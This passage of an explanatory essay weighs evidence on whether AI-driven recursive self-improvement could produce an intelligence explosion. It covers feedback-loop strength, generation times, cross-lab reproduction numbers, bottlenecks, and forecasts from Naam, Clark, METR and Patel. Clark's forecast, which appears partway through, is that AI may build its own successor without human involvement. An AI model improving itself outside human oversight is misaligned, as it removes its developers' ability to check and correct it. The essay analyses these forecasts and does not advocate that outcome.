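Another of their methods suggests a weak loop. It estimates the gain in research by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. A laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach a gain of 0.15. No laboratory has published this share. Since no share can exceed 100%, OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows only that coding agents used less than 1% of research compute six months earlier.

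In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also leaves out economic loops, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Nobody has measured them well, and they are slower than the research loop because companies have to build data centres.

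### How fast the loop can turn

Even in a loop strong enough to accelerate, each round takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds, when an agent rewrites the software around it, to months for a better method of pre-training and decades for a new way of making chips. The first row of the table of doublings implies infinite efficiency after 41 months, but only if the doublings keep getting shorter, with the 51st taking less than a second. If there is a shortest possible generation time, growth can be very fast but can't become infinite in a finite time.

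*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The number rises with the boost an improvement gives to later research and falls with the rate at which research gets harder. If it is 1.5 and each new model takes six months to develop, an improvement's effect can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does in the meantime.

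Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can form a self-amplifying loop even when none could do so alone. Suppose two equally matched companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on gains of 0.4 to the other through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.1. An estimate based on one company can therefore understate the feedback in the whole industry.

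A burst can end when AI doesn't help with one part of the work. If training takes two steps that use equal resources, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, total efficiency only about doubles. Crossing the 15% threshold would therefore not prove that an explosion was under way. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion, because growth depends on what happens later.

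He expects progress to accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a high but steady growth rate, and eventually level off. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even without an explosion.

### Naam's doubts and the case for a faster loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. His 2014 argument relied on an assumed cost curve, and the new one adds data from the laboratories. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, that further progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating.

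OpenAI's figures on human intervention support the first point. The second and third depend on the returns parameter and on how well researchers can replace chips, which are both uncertain. Epoch's index supports the fourth, because the best score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. But the rate could also stay steady if AI's contribution were growing while ideas were getting harder to find.

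In October Naam added an essay on the diminishing returns of running many agents at once. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The predicted numbers seem reasonable, given Anthropic's 30,000 agents. But if those agents have not doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period, the average agent adds far less than a human researcher.

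In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in the result. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

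The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026, he says, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks persistence also produces results in AI research, where many easy discoveries remain. The comparison is weakest where chips are scarce, because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, but the only way to be sure that a new training method works at full scale may be to train a very large model with it.

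The most recent evidence for a faster loop is a METR report on Anthropic, which Noahpinion discussed in November. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That share applies only to the increase in speed, so if Anthropic had gone from 10 points a year to 15, AI would account for four of the five added points. METR's result relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal index of ability, so outsiders can't yet check whether it conflicts with the steady rise in Epoch's index.
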